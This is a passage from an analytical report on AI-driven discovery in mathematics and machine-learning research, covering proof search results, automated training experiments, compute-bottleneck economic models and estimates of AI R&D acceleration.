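Simulation can replace some of these tests, but only where it is accurate. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that calculating a crystal's stability takes hours and gives only an indirect indication, while trying to make the crystal can take months and produce a result that people still have to interpret. Drug trials in people take even longer.

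Scarce materials also limit some searches. Robots can dispense a millionth of a litre at a time, so a small supply of a rare ingredient lasts for more tests. Automation does not help when the successful recipe needs more of an ingredient than the world produces, which was BASF's problem with osmium.

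## AI searches for proofs and algorithms, 2023 to 2026

A trial in mathematics needs only computing, without slow reactions or scarce ingredients, and a machine can check the result. If making trials easy to run reveals many overlooked techniques in any field, it should do so in mathematics first.

The machine check is also far more reliable than a drug screen. An AI or a person writes the proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that a small trusted program called the kernel has to accept each proof. Lean's developers also recommend running proofs through separately written checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

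A reliable check makes a low hit rate tolerable. In the earlier example of 100,000 candidates, fewer than 2% of the apparent successes were real. A proof checker would reject every bad candidate, so every apparent success would be real, even at a hit rate of one in a thousand.

Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. If a mistake in a definition turns a problem into a claim about all numbers of a kind that doesn't exist, the claim is automatically true, and Lean will accept a proof that has no bearing on the real problem. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth having.

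AI proofs were much less reliable without formal checking. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose answers they had not published. The Sociable reports that publicly available models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but experts found only two correct.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, searches for short programs instead of proofs. A person supplies a program with one function left blank and a way to score the output. The system picks two good programs from its collection, shows them to a language model in order of score, and asks for a better version. It runs the new program, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. It keeps the collection in separate groups so one early success doesn't dominate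 the search. Periodically, it empties the worst half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from a surviving group.

Its best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, where each point has n coordinates and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The card game Set is the case with four coordinates, since each card has four features with three options each. The largest collection without a valid "set" has 20 cards.

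With eight coordinates there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and more than 10⁷⁰⁰ ways to choose 512 of them. FunSearch searched for programs that gave each point a priority, rather than searching these collections directly. A fixed procedure then went through the points in order of priority, highest first, and added each one unless it completed a line. Each program's score was the number of points in the final collection. Short programs can describe only collections that have some pattern, as very large cap sets tend to.

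FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, 16 more than the largest that mathematicians had found. A computer can check the result quickly by going through the 130,816 pairs of points and confirming that the third point on each pair's line is not in the set. Finding the set took much more work. A run involved about a million programs, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. A group that stopped after ten runs would have had a 75% chance of missing it.

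AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models and can edit whole files of code. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice on 4 × 4 matrices, once on blocks and once inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

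The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by making small numerical adjustments. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program until it searched better, and the improved program found the new method. A method from 1970 takes only 46 multiplications, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, so it doesn't work on the blocks of a larger matrix. The new method does, and it saves about 2% of the multiplications at each level of subdivision into blocks.

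The group also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. That is a high success rate, but every problem asked for a construction that a program could score. A cap set of 500 points scores higher than one of 490, so the scores can guide the search toward better answers. There is usually no similar way to score a proof with one gap.

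### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, many of which call for a proof. In Patel's 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that people had tried AI systems on about 1,100 of them. Within a few months, AI had helped to solve about 50, and roughly 600 were still open.

Almost all of the 50 problems had essentially no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually without writing anything up. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. These techniques had been overlooked in the same way as Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, and AI found many of them.

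Tao warned against judging the tools by the successes people post on social media. In systematic sweeps, an AI solved any given problem only about 1 or 2% of the time. The total looked impressive because each trial took so few resources that people could try every problem and keep the successes.

Then progress nearly stopped. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run the best models on every problem at once. These produced minor observations and some solutions already in the literature, but no further solution by AI alone. People working with several AI tools still solved a problem occasionally.

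The plateau shows that the 1 to 2% reflects a few problems within the models' reach, with the rest almost entirely out of it. If each of the 600 open problems had had a 1% chance of being solved at every attempt, three sweeps should have solved about 18, and the chance of solving none would have been about one in 70 million (0.99¹⁸⁰⁰). Once the models had solved the easy problems, running the models again added very little.

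Tao compared the models to machines that could jump two metres, higher than any person, in the dark among cliffs of unknown height. They soon reached the top of every low cliff. They could not jump partway up a higher one, hold on and continue from there, because the models were bad at identifying partial progress and retained nothing from a session after it ended. He expected the next big advance in the models to let them solve a few more problems.

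### Every known technique on every open problem

Patel also asked Tao how big the overhang is, that is, whether applying every known technique to every open problem would add enormously to knowledge or not very much.

Tao said that nobody yet had the data for a full answer. Mathematicians already start a new problem by trying the standard methods one at a time, and when one works, the result can be worth publishing. But papers in the top journals are usually about problems where existing methods get about 80% of the way and somebody has to invent a technique for the rest. The AI tools he had used were good at applying existing methods and made about as many slips as he did. When none of the standard methods worked, the tools' suggestions wasted more time than they saved.

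He therefore expected known techniques to solve some problems considered hard, especially those that had received little attention. A few famous problems might also have an easier solution that everyone had missed. People who then tried the same tools on their own favourite problems would again succeed 1 or 2% of the time.

Tao also suggested how to get the missing data. Mathematicians have rarely run experiments on their own methods, such as trying two techniques on a thousand problems to see which works more often. With AI, such experiments take little work. Standard sets of problems would also help, by preventing companies from publishing only their successes.

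### OpenAI's 372 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it got results on about 9% of them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's slower and more thorough service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

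According to OpenAI's figures, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, were fully solved, and another 27% were solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the hit rate to about 6%. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed for the whole collection that the formal statements matched the original problems.

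OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others depended on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Errors may take longer to find in the papers without Lean proofs, because someone has to check those papers by reading them.

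Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. Even the higher figure is roughly a month's salary for an American mathematics professor. At that price, Helm-Burger seems right that a search can pay for itself in mathematics when few attempts succeed.

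Neglect explains these results less well than it explained those on the Erdős problems. The results covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important on a list. If OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate on them was 18%, compared with about 8% on the other 3,500 on the list. If it tried fewer, its rate on the important problems was higher. The ranking may be poor, and some of the 90 results cover only special cases, but there is no sign that the model succeeded mainly on problems nobody had worked on.

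### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking of the October results concerned the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends it to nearly all complex numbers s. Bernhard Riemann showed that the places where this function is zero control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some easy ones, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. In 1859 he conjectured that they all lie on the centre line, where it is 1/2.

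Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrow as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model then proved, in 199 pages, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. It also implies that the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring slowly growing factors. For x = 10²⁴, which has about 1.8 × 10²² primes below it, the error is at most about 10²¹. The full hypothesis would lower that bound to about 10¹².

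A proof of the full hypothesis came six weeks later. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found one, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was unlikely to be of the wrong statement, because experts had already written the hypothesis into Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for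 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

Understanding the proof will take far longer. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At a hundred pages a day, it would take almost seven years to read.

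It is hard to say whether this proof counts as an overlooked technique. Even if every ingredient was in print decades ago, nobody could have produced a proof in this form then, because no tool could write or check 17 million lines. But much of that length may be unnecessary. If somebody shortens the argument to a few hundred pages of older mathematics, then number theorists did overlook it, and it would be the most surprising case in this debate because so many people had looked for it.

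### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) names no algorithms and gives no methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard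 used in online finance.

An attack on a cipher is a technique in this report's sense, and people have had strong reasons to look for attacks. Intelligence agencies pay mathematicians to find them, and criminals could make a fortune from them. A lack of motive can't explain why nobody had published these weaknesses, although an agency may have known about them and kept them secret. Until the companies release their methods, outsiders can't tell whether the models applied known mathematics more persistently than people had or came up with something new.

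### Known methods and new ideas

Nobody has sorted the 372 October results by how much each depends on a new idea. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them. Seventy-eight of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples, where a single object disproves a general claim. Most of the others are general proofs, so the model did more than search for counterexamples.

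The individual results that people have examined look mostly like combinations of known methods, but such a combination can evidently be worth as much as a new method. The paper on the zeros of the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with certain properties, but its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality as "nothing much", followed by a question mark. Yet number theorists had not imagined that anyone would prove such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who had done one of the proofs in the release would get "an instant Fields Medal".

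The only account of how the Riemann proof was found is Alpöge's, which MoveTheNeedle.news summarises in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This also sounds like a combination of ideas, but the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in the proof that need explaining.

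Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, drew the distinction well before the proof appeared. In Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, he contrasted connecting two mountains of existing theory with building a new mountain. As an example of a connection, he gave a conversation between the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Montgomery had a formula for how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced, and Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. An AI that knows both fields shouldn't need such a conversation to find the connection. Patel put an earlier AI result in the same class. It disproved Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

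Fermat's last theorem shows why building new theories also matters. Its proof connects elliptic curves with modular forms, and mathematicians had to develop both theories before anyone could ask how they were linked. Trying every technique known in 1850 would not have proved the theorem, because the techniques it needed did not exist yet. New theories therefore act like the new ingredients in Jones's model of recipes, and a machine that only combines existing theories will eventually run short of useful combinations.

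A proof checker can't identify new theories of this kind. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and a few years later Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion using ideas that became group theory. Lean would have given the same result for complete versions of both proofs. Mathematicians took about a century to see how much more valuable Galois's approach was, so a theory as important as group theory could be sitting unnoticed in OpenAI's 722 papers.

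Most of the results probably combine known methods, though the evidence for this comes from a few famous cases. If so, the October release is the best evidence yet for an innovation overhang, because the knowledge was already published, each trial took a few hours of computing, and hundreds of results appeared at once.

### More trials or better models

The hit rates are hard to compare because each comes from a different set of problems.

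| Search | Problems tried | Solved | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps of the Erdős problems | hundreds per sweep | a few | 1–2% |
| First Proof, public models | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| First Proof, OpenAI's unreleased model | 10 | perhaps 5 | 50% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 (rumour) | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The August figures come from a rumour that the number theorist Frank Calegari passed on in *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026). If they are right, OpenAI went from 10 solutions to 372 in two months, a 37-fold increase. A factor of 8 in that increase comes from trying more problems and a factor of about 4.7 from a higher success rate, so by this measure the extra attempts contributed more.

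That calculation could easily be wrong. The ten August solutions were complete, whereas the October count includes special cases. The August solutions may also have been only the best of a larger number, since a reader of Calegari's blog had heard that OpenAI had many unreleased results. The October problems may have been easier, too. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a hit rate of 45%. Models have surely not become worse since then, so the problems in that case must have been very different.

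First Proof avoids the difficulty, because both groups of models were given the same ten problems. The Stack reports that OpenAI's unreleased model may have solved five, compared with two for the public models. But OpenAI says its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems submitted the best of a few attempts. Some of the difference therefore comes from extra attempts and human judgement.

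Better models probably explain most of the rise in the hit rate, and the number of problems attempted explains how that rate produced hundreds of results. More attempts per problem could in principle also explain the October rate, since a model with a 2% chance at each attempt would solve 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, of its problems in five independent attempts. But repeated attempts by similar models added almost nothing during the Erdős plateau. The October results also took little computing. Leech and colleagues infer from the three-hour average that OpenAI did not use the swarms of 10,000 agents per problem that it had used before.

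FunSearch generated millions of programs with small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of programs, and stronger models improve its results. A better generator of candidates reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of about a thousand.

The later models also seem to have overcome part of the weakness that Tao described. Four other papers in the October release cite the result on the zeta function. The 62-page proof about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions (a version of Hilbert's tenth problem) uses two other new results from the release. So the model was building on its own partial progress, although the sign error shows that mistakes can spread the same way.

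Progress has been very fast. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, points out that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. Better models come partly from more computing, so this progress does not clearly support the view that computing matters little. Abundant computing helps to train the model, lets it think for hours about each problem, and makes it possible to try thousands of problems.

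The causes are even harder to separate for the Riemann hypothesis. Calegari wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that he did not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing, but that it was surely some of both. OpenAI's earlier result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure either, so the three-hour average does not indicate how much time or computing that result took.

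The proof answers one common objection to counting AI's successes, that the models solve whichever famous problems happen to be easy for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that this objection was reasonable for earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as adding that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

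OpenAI could settle much of the remaining question by running its August model on the 4,000 October problems, once with three hours of computing per problem and once with thirty. If the older model came close to 372 results with thirty hours, more trials would have been enough. If it levelled off far below that, as the models did on the Erdős problems, the better model would account for the difference.

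## AI agents searching for better training methods, 2024 to 2026

A program can test a new way of training a language model almost as easily as it can check a proof. It can change the training code, train a small model for a few minutes, and measure how well the model predicts text. But this test is much less reliable than a proof checker, because results from small models may not hold for large ones.

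Unlike new catalysts, any better training methods that agents find can help developers train better agents, which may then find methods that the earlier ones missed.

The first agents worked fast, but human experts gained more from extra time. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave agents and human experts the same AI research problems. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours for each problem. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 they scored twice as high. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents tried to reproduce 19 known improvements to the training code of a small model, and struggled even with detailed hints.

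### Karpathy's 700 experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his project for training small language models. He called the method autoresearch. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent could rewrite the training code, which was only 630 lines long.

In each experiment, the agent changed the code. The program then trained the model for five minutes on one graphics processor and measured how well the model predicted text that was not in its training data. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent kept changes that improved the score, undid those that made it worse, and could run about twelve experiments an hour.

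The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them, just under 3%, helped. It found these on a model with 12 layers, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that they also worked on one with 24. Karpathy measures progress by the time it takes to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time a machine with eight H100 processors needs to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI's original training took seven days on 32 of the chips available then. The agent's changes cut nanochat's time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%.

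If the twenty changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%. Few researchers would spend an afternoon looking for a gain that small. The 700 trials took about 58 hours on one processor, and each later training run saves about 1.8 processor-hours, so the savings exceed the computing used in the search after about 33 runs, not counting the computing used to run the agent. An 11% saving on a model that costs $100 million to train would be worth $11 million on the first training run.

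Most of the changes adjusted settings. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions new constants for AdamW, the rule that sets how far each weight moves in a training step, and an extra multiplier in the part of the network that compares words with one another. The agent also changed the random seed, which determines the starting weights. A gain from a new seed is luck rather than a technique, and keeping every change that improves the score means keeping some that helped only by chance. The result on the larger model suggests that much of the gain was real. Karpathy wrote that none of it was ground-breaking research, but that he had not found these improvements when he tuned the code by hand.

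Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automatic tuning methods that large companies have used for years. Kahn points out that those methods mostly vary designs at random or by simulated evolution, whereas an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. In a second round, Karpathy told his agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent added new components as well as new settings, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. This was roughly what Helm-Burger had proposed, taking ideas that were already public and trying them in code that lacked them.

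The same loop works on other software. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, used it on Liquid, a program for building web pages. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid over twenty years, yet about 120 experiments made it 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison attributes much of the improvement to the project's 974 automated tests, which showed immediately whether a change had broken anything.

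Dan Woods used the method, with a weaker test, to make a very large language model run on a laptop. One change stored most of the model's weights in two bits each instead of four. Claude, which ran the experiments, judged the output to be just as good, but Woods later found that the two-bit version could no longer use tools properly.

### Gains that do not add up

Karpathy's twenty changes did add up with one another. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, are more concerned with what happens when the same agent searches again. They compare it to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. If λ is the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, the share still unfound is

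λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H),

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements.

Suppose that people find half of the remaining improvements each year, and that an agent can find 40% of all improvements. After one year of human work, 50% remain. The agent then finds 40% of those, which leaves 30% of the original total and saves people about nine months of work. But a second run finds nothing more, and people go on halving the remainder each year, as before.

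In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent contributes the equivalent of about a week of professional work to well-studied code, and in another they estimate about a month. These estimates, from the spring of 2026, are loose, but under either one a second run would not double the gain.

Better agents can find harder improvements, so the model predicts that progress will come in jumps, much as it did on the Erdős problems. Whether agents' discoveries speed up further discoveries depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agent's ability. If there are many, each generation of agents finds enough of them to make the next gain in ability larger than the last. If there are few, people have to find the harder improvements before agents can advance much further.

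The best public record of such improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One cut training time by about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another cut it by about 0.9% by merging two operations. Muon, a new rule for updating weights that people developed during the contest, cut it by 21%.

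However, many of the human records were shallow too. One 8% saving came from installing a newer version of the software. Four records are too few to show that agents have worse ideas than people, and nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded either group's successes. One agent also noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

Where the ideas came from matters more for the question of an overhang. By a rough classification, ideas that contestants copied directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it a further 3.0 times faster, and new inventions only a further 1.6 times. Most of the speed-up therefore came from knowledge that was already public, which supports Helm-Burger's picture of loose threads. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the early records only updated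 an old program with methods that leading researchers were already using.

An improvement can also stop helping as the rest of the code changes. When the AI company Prime Intellect ran its own automated searches on the speedrun, it removed components one at a time to see which still helped. Some were making results worse, and removing them improved the record.

### Small tests and large models

A discovery on a small model can carry over to a large one. Muon was discovered on a small model, and developers have since used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Karpathy's changes also carried over to a larger model, but this was a much easier test because that model is still tiny by commercial standards.

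Small tests appear to miss the most valuable improvements. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, and the switch to transformers accounts for most of the improvement they could explain.

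An agent that tests new training methods only with small amounts of computing could reject one that works better with large amounts. Suppose a new method needs four times as much computing as the old one in a test of one unit, but its relative efficiency grows with the fifth root of the computing used. It would match the old method at about 1,000 units and be about 16 times as efficient at a billion.

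Tests at several sizes would reveal the trend, because the disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold at ten units and 1.6-fold at a hundred. But the three tests together take 111 units instead of one, so a fixed computing budget covers less than a hundredth as many ideas. Karpathy expects companies to let swarms of agents tune small models, then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger models. This approach saves a lot of computing, but it would discard this method at the first stage.

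### Joining computing and labour in one formula

If large tests are necessary, adding more AI researchers without more computing may achieve little. Economists describe how two inputs combine with the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is the computing available for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much computing counts, and ρ is how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are interchangeable if ρ is 1, while a negative ρ means that each limits how much progress the other can produce.

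Suppose that α is 0.5, ρ is −0.2, and computing stays fixed. As research labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32, so progress can become at most 32 times as fast. The formula is symmetrical when the weights are equal, so unlimited computing with a fixed supply of insight has the same ceiling. The value of ρ therefore matters as much to forecasts that abundant computing will reveal overlooked techniques by itself as to forecasts that rely on millions of AI researchers.

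The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, as these results for fixed computing and equal weights show.

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no ceiling |

The result also depends on the weights. If computing has a weight of 0.3 and ρ is still −0.2, unlimited labour could make progress about 410 times as fast, but unlimited computing could make it only about six times as fast.

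### Attempts to estimate the parameter

Epoch AI used the formula to argue that AI could not speed up its own development for long without more hardware. Tom Davidson sets out the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used the one for labour and capital in American manufacturing, about −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six. It concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

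Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' spending to estimate how easily computing can replace people. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily make this replacement will buy much more computing per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the strength of this response. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated σ at 2.58.

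They then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became much cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

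The two estimates differ greatly, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used one third as much computing for research as for training, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, the main quantity in the second estimate. On the other hand, if raw computing were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the first estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

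Under Helm-Burger's guess, a company that stopped training could multiply its experiments by about 17. At the reported ratio of one to three, it could only quadruple them. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, four times the computing would make progress 1.9 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when a search by AI researchers would accelerate without end. They assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

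dA/dt = θA^φF^p,

where F is the combined effort from the CES formula, θ is a constant, φ measures whether improvements get easier or harder to find, and p allows for duplicated work. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If those researchers can replace computing, F grows in proportion to A, and progress explodes when φ + p is greater than 1. Earlier research by Ege Erdil and others found this possible, but the evidence was mixed. If F has a ceiling, progress explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the explosion without any help from AI.

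### Davidson's doubts about the ceiling

Davidson thinks that estimates of ρ from the wider economy are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so applying them to a millionfold increase in labour is a huge extrapolation. Most also measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, firms find ways to use whichever input is plentiful, and the estimates move closer to zero. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

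The estimates also account for the number of workers but not for workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times, which alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 implied by Epoch's figure, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

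Better algorithms can also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a discovery halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability on the same chips. Sceptics reply that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which stays fixed. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, yet algorithms kept improving.

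Gundlach's results weaken that answer. Much of the measured improvement came from using transformers with more and more computing, which increases their advantage. If software alone drove an acceleration, computing would stay fixed and this source of progress would run out.

Finally, Davidson argues that a ceiling below ten is too low, and that one below thirty probably is too. Unlimited researchers could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early, and optimise every part of the process. They could also work on improvements that need little computing, such as the software that surrounds a finished model. If any of these approaches keeps working, a bottleneck on the others matters less. But this argument relies on a judgement, formed partly in conversation with AI researchers, about what abundant labour could do, which the two sides dispute.

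Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and expects the ceiling to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to underestimate the ceiling's effect, since in the table a ρ of −0.2 already cuts the benefit of a thousandfold increase to a third. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone could one day produce the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training computing in less than a year.

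### METR's study of Anthropic

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers.

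METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). This estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

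METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Computing for experiments is separate from computing for training, and if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

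labour^0.55 × computing^0.45,

which is the CES formula with a ρ of 0. Doubling the labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half once the extra computing is included. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, because one could also credit AI with the computing that a company buys only because AI has made it more useful.

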